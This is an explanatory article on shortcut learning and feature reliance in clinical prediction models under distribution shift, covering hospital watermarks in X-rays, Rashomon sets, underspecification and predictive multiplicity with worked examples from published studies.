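# Shortcut learning and feature reliance in clinical prediction models under distribution shift

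## What a shortcut is and what changes between hospitals

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a stained tissue slide or health record entries, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. Some models are regression equations with a handful of terms, while others are deep neural networks, which can turn raw pixels into a probability through many layers of adjustable weights.

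Such a model can score well by using a signal other than the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts the well-known case of a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a decent guess from the hospital's pneumonia rate. The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data through a relationship that may not hold where the model will be used. Scanner makes, chest drains and surgeons' skin markings have also served as shortcuts, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025). The harm usually appears under distribution shift, when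 the data a model is used on differ from the data it was developed on.

### Why training does not single out the disease

Developers start from $n$ past patients. For patient $i$ they have an input $x_i$, say an X-ray, and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. They then look for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error of the model $f_\theta$ as small as possible:

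$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation.

The formula contains inputs, labels and a penalty, but no term for how a pattern in the input came to be associated with the label. A cloudy patch in the lung and a token in the corner of the film are both pixels, and if each lowers the average loss equally, the objective does not favor the patch. A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, neither of which specifies that it should use the bird rather than the water behind it.

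Whether a model uses a pattern depends on more than how well the pattern predicts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. A bright token may well be more available than a faint infiltrate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, the spurious one can be the better predictor in the data at hand, so training can work as designed and still produce a model that relies on it. When several features would predict about equally well, the data may not determine which one the model uses, a condition called underspecification.

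### What the usual performance measures leave out

Developers test a finished model before anyone uses it. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data, while external validation uses patients from a setting that supplied none of that data. Both rely on the same few measures. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply these measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The external test covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

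AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no ability to separate the two groups, and 1 means perfect separation. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though following the model would then mean withholding advanced surgery from women almost certain to have cancer.

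Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. Both depend on a risk threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and cleared 296 of the 460 without, a specificity of 64%. Both measures count a woman with a predicted risk of 11% the same as one with a predicted risk of 95%. Neither gives the chance that a flagged patient is ill, which is what a doctor needs to know after the model flags someone. That chance was 72% here (414 of the 578 women flagged), and it depends on how common the disease is.

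Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. The ovarian test found 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so the model underestimated risk despite its excellent AUROC. A model that gave all 894 women a probability of 49% would be calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish the women with cancer from those without. Good calibration across all patients can also hide errors that cancel out between groups, and Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration for every combination of predictor values practically unachievable.

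A model that relies on tokens can have the same AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration curve as one that relies on lungs, so we can't tell from these metrics which features a model uses.

### Three things that can change between hospitals

The joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the label $Y$ factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

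Covariate shift occurs when $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as its common causes in imaging. Suppose a second hospital uses scanners from another manufacturer. The same chests now produce images with different contrast and resolution, but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis. The model can still perform badly because it was trained on few or no such images.

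Prevalence shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Sick patients look as they did before, but there are more or fewer of them. For example, ADNEX might move from the tested group, where 49% of the women had cancer, to a local hospital where 10% do. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then out of 1,000 women it flags 95 of the 100 with cancer and about 321 of the 900 without. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer falls from 72% to 23%. AUROC does not change, because the scores are distributed as before among women with cancer and among women without it. The model does lose calibration, because by Bayes' theorem the change in $P(Y)$ also changes $P(Y \mid X)$.

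$P(Y \mid X)$ can also change directly. One hospital might record pneumonia whenever a radiologist suspects it, and another only after a laboratory test, so identical films can get different labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this annotation shift, attributes it to annotation policy and annotators' experience, and warns that correcting it may require relabelling the data, which is slow.

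Real moves between hospitals mix all of these shifts, which are harder to separate than the symbols suggest. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, classifies a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift, which is debatable. If the label is bacterial pneumonia, a new virus adds another likely cause of the same cloudy lung, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too. Shortcuts are hard to classify for the same reason. When a new hospital doesn't use the metal token, the inputs change, but so does what a token or its absence indicates about pneumonia. The second change causes the wrong answers in a model that relies on tokens.

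### Shortcuts as rules that pass the wrong test

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes an in-distribution test, on new examples from the same source as the development data, but fails an out-of-distribution test, on data from a different source. Most rules a model could follow fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail the in-distribution test. Of the rules that pass the in-distribution test, only a few also pass the out-of-distribution test.

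In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it dropped to random guessing because it had learned the locations. It could also have solved the original task by learning the shapes or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on pictures with the original layout could not have shown which of the three rules it had learned.

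According to Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut is available whenever an unintended feature is associated with the label, but the architecture, loss function and optimiser influence whether the model uses it. A convolutional network could not have used location in the toy task because it applies the same filters across the whole image. More data of the same kind do not help much, because a systematic association remains in a larger sample.

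The weakness in this account is the word "intended". Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer and, for complex problems, is mostly impossible to write down. That matters in medicine, where a network might pick up a genuine sign of disease that no radiologist has described. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* later offered a more formal definition, in which a correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the task, and a shortcut exists only once a model relies on that correlation. Someone still has to decide which features are relevant. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that the sampling created, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

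### The causal account

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcuts by causes rather than by intention. They imagine a model that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken in a system of four hospitals, and whose developers also want to use it elsewhere. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark in the corner of its X-rays.

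They draw the situation as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from COVID-19 to lung opacity, because the infection clouds the lung. Another runs from COVID-19 to the watermark, because infection affects which hospital admits the patient and the hospital determines the mark. No arrow connects COVID-19 to the number of ribs. Two variables are associated when an open path links them, meaning a chain of arrows, in whatever direction, along which nothing blocks the association. Bellamy and colleagues then sort features by whether these paths survive the move to a new hospital:

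- Lung opacity is a non-shortcut feature. Every open path between it and the disease is the same in training and in use.
- The watermark is a shortcut feature. At least one open path between it and the disease exists in the four hospitals and disappears, or changes, in a fifth.
- The number of ribs is irrelevant. No open path connects it to the disease in the training data.

Suppose each of the four hospitals supplies 1,000 X-rays, with 400 COVID-19 cases at the first and 50 at each of the other three. A model that outputs 40% when it detects the first hospital's watermark and 5% otherwise is perfectly calibrated on these patients. Its AUROC is 0.78, and at a 10% threshold it has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%, without using any information about the lungs. At a fifth hospital that prints no watermark, every patient gets 5%, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the model flags nobody at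 the same threshold.

A feature can be a shortcut even if the disease does not cause it. The feature and the disease may share a cause that is present in the training hospitals but missing elsewhere, or the feature may affect the disease in one setting but not in another.

Bellamy and colleagues conclude that calling a feature a shortcut takes expert knowledge. Enough data will rule out the rib count, since any association it has with COVID-19 is a coincidence. Opacity and watermark both predict the label in the training data and will continue to, however many patients the four hospitals add. The difference between them depends on hospitals that are not in the data. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to a set of places. If the model is used only at the original four hospitals and their case mix holds steady, the watermark is a legitimate but fragile predictor.

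This argument seems right for a single pooled dataset. It is weaker when developers know which hospital each film came from, because they can then check whether a relationship varies among the hospitals they have. Bellamy and colleagues themselves mention invariant risk minimisation, a training method that uses data from several pre-specified settings and should discard shortcuts without anyone drawing a graph. But somebody has to choose the settings, and a relationship that happens to hold in all of them could break in the next one. Their own remedy is to remove the shortcut before training, which is easy for a watermark that developers can crop out but much harder for the faint, invisible signature that each manufacturer's scanner leaves across the whole image. They also describe their scheme as qualitative and informal, with no measure of how far a path must change before it stops counting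 as conserved.

### Present, encoded, relied on

Even if a researcher shows that X-rays contain information about the hospital or the patient's race, a particular diagnostic model may not use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, using the structure of a neural network. Most of the network's layers turn the image into a list of numbers called the representation (1,024 numbers in one common architecture). The last layer, called the prediction layer, computes the probability from a weighted sum of those numbers. Information in the image may therefore be missing from the representation, or it may be in the representation but not affect the probability.

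A popular test examines only the network's internal representation. The researcher freezes a network trained to detect disease, replaces its prediction layer and trains the new layer to predict an attribute such as race. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes that attribute. The "reading race" study, which had found that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity from X-rays, ran this test on disease models and concluded that such models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

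Glocker and colleagues object that the conclusion does not follow. They imagine a network that classifies coloured shapes and represents each one with two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, where $z_1 + z_2$ gives the colour and $z_1 - z_2$ gives the shape. A new prediction layer could identify shape perfectly from these numbers, even though the original layer, which adds them to get colour, would give the same answer whatever the shape. A new layer's success is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. They compare the method to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity.

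Feature reliance means that the model's predictions, or its accuracy, also depend on the feature. It is still easy to mistake encoding for reliance. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software framework for finding shortcuts in medical imaging models, defines a shortcut signal as $I(E;A \mid Y) > 0$, meaning that the representation $E$ carries information about an attribute $A$ beyond what the label $Y$ explains. This is a definition of encoding, and the colour network above would satisfy it for shape without relying on shape.

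### Overfitting and leakage

A model can test well and then perform poorly for reasons other than shortcuts. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, such as a link between rib count and COVID-19 among a few dozen patients. It performs poorly on new patients from the same hospital, so a properly held-out in-distribution test reveals the problem, and more data from the same source improves the model. The watermark model passes that test, and more data from the same four hospitals would only reinforce the association it learned.

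Data leakage makes a model's test results unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They gathered reports of such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Sometimes the training and test sets overlap, as in a histopathology study that put images from the same patients in both and claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. Sometimes the model has a feature it should not have, as when a study used anti-hypertensive drugs to predict hypertension. Leakage usually inflates the measured performance even relative to how the model would do on the next patient in the same ward. The watermark, by contrast, is also on that patient's film, so the AUROC of 0.78 is accurate as long as the model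 stays at the same hospital.

Shortcuts and leakage overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers test a model in one place and claim that it works in others. By that definition, the watermark model is a case of leakage if its developers advertise it for every hospital. A drug used as a model input can be a case of leakage or a shortcut, depending on when doctors prescribe it. If they prescribe it only after the diagnosis, it will not be in the record when the model has to make its prediction, so using it in development is leakage. If they prescribe it earlier, on suspicion, the model can legitimately use it, but it then relies on the prescribing habits of those particular doctors.

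## Why equally accurate models can use different features

Suppose that hospital A X-rays its frailest patients in bed with a portable scanner, which leaves a mark on the film. A certain lung sign appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. So does the mark, because patients with pneumonia are more often too ill to walk to the X-ray room. Among the sick, the sign and the mark are independent, so a patient with one is no more likely to have the other, and the same holds among the healthy. For 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, the counts are:

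| Lung sign | Scanner mark | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 640 | 40 |
| Yes | No | 160 | 160 |
| No | Yes | 160 | 160 |
| No | No | 40 | 640 |

A model that flags everyone with the lung sign misses 200 sick patients and flags 200 healthy ones, an error rate of 20%. A model that flags everyone with the mark also makes 400 mistakes, and the two models share only 80 of them. They have the same AUROC as well. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, the chance that only the sick one has the feature is 0.8 × 0.8, and pairs in which both or neither have it count half:

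$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

Yet the models give different answers for all 640 patients who have exactly one of the two features, which is 32% of the total.

A network does not have to choose between them. If it scores each patient by the number of features present (0, 1 or 2), the sick have scores of 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the healthy have the reverse. The AUROC is then

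$$0.64(0.32 + 0.64) + 0.32 \times 0.64 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 \times 0.04 + 0.32 \times 0.32 + 0.04 \times 0.64) = 0.896$$

Training minimises the average logarithmic loss, which falls from 0.50 with one feature to 0.37 with both. Training therefore favours models that use the mark, even though the mark only reflects how the hospital moves its patients. The error rate stays at 20% because half of the 640 patients with exactly one feature are sick, so any rule based on these two features misclassifies half of them.

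### Rashomon sets and model reliance

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class that perform nearly as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write the set as

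$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $L(f)$ is a model's loss on held-out data, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class, and $\epsilon$ is the margin the researcher tolerates. Researchers cannot list the whole set for a neural network, so they train the same architecture many times and keep the runs whose loss falls within the margin.

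*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.3 per day fits $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ equally well. In the paper's simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

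D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best model for the development data has to use a spurious feature. Identically trained models should fail in the same way when there is a structural conflict, but in different ways when the training procedure is underspecified. Hospital A has both problems. The lung model and the mark model have the same error rate, but the model with the lowest logarithmic loss uses both features, so well-trained models will share some dependence on the mark.

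To measure that dependence, a researcher can permute a feature, which means shuffling its values among the patients, and see how much the error $e$ rises. This rise is the model reliance, also known as permutation importance:

$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = e(f \text{ with feature } j \text{ permuted}) - e(f)$$

Permuting the mark leaves it on about half of the sick and half of the healthy, so it no longer carries information. The mark model's error rises from 20% to 50%, a reliance of 30 percentage points, while its reliance on the lung sign is zero. For the lung model, the two reliances are reversed. If a model counts both features and guesses at random when exactly one is present, its error rises from 20% to 35% whichever feature is permuted.

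In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended the idea from one model to the Rashomon set. Their "model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) summarises it as a bound on a variable's importance across all the well-performing models. At hospital A, among all rules with the minimum error of 20%, reliance on the mark ranges from 0 to 30 points, so at least one equally accurate rule does not use the mark.

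The range depends on the measure of performance. No model can get its logarithmic loss below 0.50 without information from the mark. Any model with a lower loss must therefore get worse when the mark is shuffled, and if the margin admits only such models, the bottom of the range is above zero. The developers would then have to accept a higher loss at hospital A to be rid of the mark. (Permutation can mislead when features are correlated, since it produces combinations of values that no real patient has.)

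### What tips training towards one solution

A neural network starts training from random weights, goes through the data in a random order and often uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step. The random seed fixes these draws. Apicella and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 models per condition on five public datasets, none of them clinical. On the three tabular datasets, the starting weights had the largest effect. Models with different starting weights varied more in accuracy, so fewer of them came within the margin of the best. These smaller sets still generally had higher ambiguity than the larger sets obtained by varying data order or dropout. Ambiguity is the share of test cases on which at least two models in a set give different answers. The result is striking because adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity. On the two image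 datasets, the sources of randomness differed much less in their effects.

Networks also tend to learn simple or prominent features first. A linear model shows part of the reason. Suppose the mark and the lung sign predict pneumonia equally well, but the mark is three times as bright, and all weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and its first step moves the mark's weight three times as far as the lung sign's. The model then multiplies the mark's weight by an input three times as large, so the mark contributes nine times as much to the output. As predictions improve, the errors shrink, and so do the updates that increase the lung sign's weight.

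If training ran to completion without a penalty on large weights, this linear model would end up using both features fully. Stopping early or adding such a penalty preserves some of the mark's early advantage. In a deep network, simple features probably have a similar advantage, because one early filter may be enough to detect a simple feature, while a subtle one may require several layers to become useful together.

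Architecture affects how easily a network can compute a feature, and sometimes whether it can do so at all. The convolutional network that could not use location to tell stars from moons is an example. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extended the Rashomon set to cover several model classes and their hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. They found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between model classes. Two teams with the same patients and equally accurate models could therefore name different leading predictors because one team fitted decision trees and the other a linear model.

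### Retinas, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in two imaging models designed for real-world use and in a published model for hospital records. They retrained each model with small changes, usually only a new random seed, and confirmed that the copies performed about equally well on ordinary test data. They then tested the copies under conditions that the ordinary test did not measure separately.

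The retinal model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers made ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights at fine-tuning, the stage in which a network already trained on everyday photographs learns the medical task. The copies' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. Scores vary more on small samples, but a comparison that allowed for this still favoured a real difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so developers could not have used the standard test to choose between them. The study covered only ten models and one unfamiliar camera type, and the researchers did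 not identify the image features behind the difference.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. To see whether small groups alone could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the variation many times. The variation was consistent with chance for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III (2,619 images, p = 0.54) and type V (109 images, p = 0.42). Only type IV had a low p-value (798 images, p = 0.03). If the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

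The kidney model estimates, every six hours, a hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Its data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2015. The 15 copies of the model used three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, with five random seeds for each type. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test data. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many cases a model catches and how many of its alarms are correct, ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 after adjustment for how common the condition is.

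Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning with a broad routine panel, but those who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other hours with a smaller panel. The hour and the accompanying tests can therefore help predict risk, even though kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day. The researchers shifted the patients' records by a fixed number of hours, and in a second test they also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between copies, especially after both changes. Two copies that differed only in seed were compared more closely. Both predicted substantially different risks after the changes, but one was far more sensitive than the other. Most of the decisions that flipped in one copy were for different patients or times than those that flipped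 in the other.

This is the most direct of the three cases because the researchers changed particular features and observed the effect on the output. However, kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contain real information about the patient, so part of the drop in performance may reflect the loss of a legitimate signal. Privacy measures had also distorted the values in the dataset, which makes it suitable only for studying methods. In a preliminary check, a copy trained without any timestamp did just as well on the ordinary test, so the models did not need the recorded time to reach that performance.

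D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as conservative, since changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models a training procedure could return. They found a similar result outside medicine, when they trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a version's accuracy hardly predicted its correlation.

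### How often the models disagree about a patient

Testing a model on groups of patients doesn't show how many individual patients would get a different prediction from another copy of it. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to measure this in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For 1,000 of them, they used five kinds of medical image (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays) and four architectures, with 50 copies for each combination. These copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The other 500 networks were for an experiment on model size.

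Two copies counted as equally good if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped. By this standard, all but two of the first 1,000 networks were as good as the best in their group. The standard is lenient, particularly for breast ultrasound, where the test set had only 156 images. For one architecture, ultrasound networks with error rates of 9.6% and 21% would count as equal. McNemar's test, which compares two models image by image, was much stricter in some groups. On the abdominal CT test set, only 12% of the other copies of the ConvNeXt architecture were indistinguishable from the best one by this test, although choosing the best of 50 after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. "Equally valid" in this work therefore sometimes means that there were too few images to tell the models apart.

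Conflicting predictions for the same patient from models of equal overall performance are known as predictive multiplicity. To measure it, Lockfisch and colleagues calculated how often two randomly chosen copies would give an image the same diagnosis. If $n_c$ of the $M$ copies choose class $c$, the proportion of agreeing pairs is

$$\mathrm{PPA} = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{M(M-1)}$$

The share of pairs of model copies that agree is rescaled so that 1 means all copies agree and 0 means they split as evenly as possible. Suppose 45 of 50 copies call a tumour malignant and 5 call it benign. About 82% of pairs agree, compared with 49% for an even split, so the rescaled value is 0.64.

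The share of images with any disagreement among copies ranged from 1.2% (blood cells with ConvNeXt) to 50% (breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2). The 50% figure overstates how often two copies disagree, because an image counts as unstable if even one copy out of 50 gives a different answer. Two random copies from the breast ultrasound group agreed on about 89% of images. If a patient's hospital had used a different copy, the chance of a different answer would therefore have been about 11% on average, with the disagreements concentrated in the difficult images.

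Theory suggested that copies of a larger network would disagree more, because larger networks can draw more intricate boundaries between classes. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million and found that the effect of size on agreement depended on whether accuracy improved. On the OCT scans and the breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and stability barely changed. But about 5% of the chest X-rays switched between stable and unstable when the larger network replaced the smaller one, so the overall figures did not show the change in which patients had unstable predictions.

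The link between accuracy and disagreement is partly arithmetic. When two models give different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two blood-cell models with 1% error rates can disagree on at most 2% of images, whatever features they use.

Lockfisch and colleagues measured differences in models' predictions, which do not establish that the models use different features. Two perfectly accurate models would never disagree, even if one used the lung and the other used a mark that happened to accompany every case of disease. Conversely, two models that use the same lung sign can disagree about a borderline patient because their thresholds differ slightly.

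### Comparing the features themselves

Bensmail compared the genes that 10,000 logistic regressions used to tell tumour samples from normal tissue in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public data collection. There was one regression for each combination of 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. For a given division and strength, this kind of regression has only one best solution, so the random seed has no effect.

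Mean accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly regularised models, but their top-ranked genes differed. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The penalty's effect on the weights probably explains part of this difference. Under a very strong penalty, a gene's weight mostly reflects its own association with cancer, whereas under a weak penalty it reflects what the gene adds once the others are in the model.

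Researchers often average importance scores over many models and publish the top genes, but the resulting list may not closely match any single model. In Bensmail's simulation, 43 of 50 simulated researchers published a list that combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any single model they had fitted. Refitting a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples of its patients gave a more scattered result. The refit most similar to the averaged list contained 23 of its 50 genes, and no gene in the list appeared in all 20 refits.

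These rankings come from attribution methods, which assign each input a share of a prediction. Bensmail applied them to 200 patients per division who were hard for a separate reference model to classify. The differences were reproducible for individual genes but not for biological pathways, and many genes rise and fall together, so the models may have been using different genes to measure much of the same biology. These results don't show that either group of genes is a shortcut.

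In a genetic experiment, D'Amour and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they needed no attribution method to identify them. Neighbouring genetic variants are often so strongly correlated that a risk score needs only one from each cluster. The researchers used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A score's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). The usual rule for picking a variant from each cluster did slightly better than random selection in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

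It is harder to establish which features a network uses. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of models that gave the same answer for the same input and measured how many of their most important features overlapped. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lower when the models had different starting weights than when they differed in data order or dropout. This contrast was weaker on images. Models that gave the same answer therefore did not always share the same important features. The researchers caution that different attribution maps do not prove that the networks have different internal mechanisms. Their datasets also covered spoken letters, digits, waveforms, clothes and everyday objects rather than clinical data.

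### When all the models agree

An ensemble combines several models. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only when all members agreed and otherwise left the case to a doctor. At hospital A, an ensemble of a lung model and a mark model would leave 640 of the 2,000 patients to a doctor and answer for the other 1,360. It would be wrong about 80 of those 1,360, an error rate of 6% instead of 20%.

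On the real images, abstention made the remaining answers more accurate and usually more stable. With the ResNet50 architecture on abdominal CT, for example, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of images, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 97.5%. Breast ultrasound was the main exception, with measured stability falling from 90.0% to 87.9% with ResNet50 and from 89.4% to 87.0% with EfficientNetB2. The researchers consider the ensemble figures conservative because they could not check an answer when the second ensemble abstained. Larger ensembles also answered fewer cases, so part of the gain in accuracy came from not answering the difficult ones.

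Abstention can't detect an error that every network makes. If ten networks at hospital A had all learned the mark, they would agree on all 2,000 patients, never abstain and get 400 wrong. This is quite likely here because the mark lowers the loss in every training run, and changing the seed alters only what the data don't determine. If hospital B used the portable scanner for everyone, all ten networks would flag every patient there and still agree perfectly.

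Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that the copies consistently misclassified, and larger ensembles made the same errors. The researchers attribute these errors to systematic biases that the networks share. The cause could be a shortcut or the training labels. The researchers had labeled uncertain findings as present for three of the five conditions and as absent for the other two, and every copy would learn those labels. They did not test which features were responsible.

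D'Amour and colleagues also point out that an ensemble that averages its members' predictions instead of abstaining may do no better in a new setting than one carefully chosen member, if some of the members generalise poorly. Choosing that member requires a test that isolates the feature in question, such as shifting the clock in the kidney records.

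## Signals left by scanners, devices and hospitals

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York uses portable scanners to X-ray patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department. These scanners leave traces in the images that a neural network can learn to associate with disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe an obvious example from Mount Sinai in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta, and the emergency department used machines from Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white. A network trained to tell the two departments apart classified all 6,254 test films correctly. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, appearing in 41.1% of portable films against 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The researchers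 noticed the inverted colours only later, when they inspected the images by hand.

A signal that is easy to read may still be of little use for prediction. If a model uses only one sign, which is either present or absent, its AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{sign} \mid \text{sick}) - P(\text{sign} \mid \text{healthy})\big]$$

Among portable films, 94% of those with pneumonia and 92% of those without it came from the wards. A model using only the department would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.51. The signal becomes useful when sites differ greatly in how much disease they record.

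### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest films from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap came from differences between the patients, since most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients and all the Indiana films were of outpatients. The labels probably contributed too, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist named pneumonia as a possibility.

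One network learned to identify the hospital system each film came from, and was correct for 99.98% of Mount Sinai films, 99.95% of NIH films and 95.6% of Indiana films. The metal tokens helped, but the network could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Because the network was trained for this task, its success shows only that the films contain information about their source.

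There is evidence that networks trained to detect pneumonia rely on signs of which hospital system a film came from. A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two systems together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The combined figure is higher because it includes pairs in which a patient with pneumonia comes from one system and a patient without it comes from the other. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the films with pneumonia and only 20% of those without, so knowing the hospital system is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

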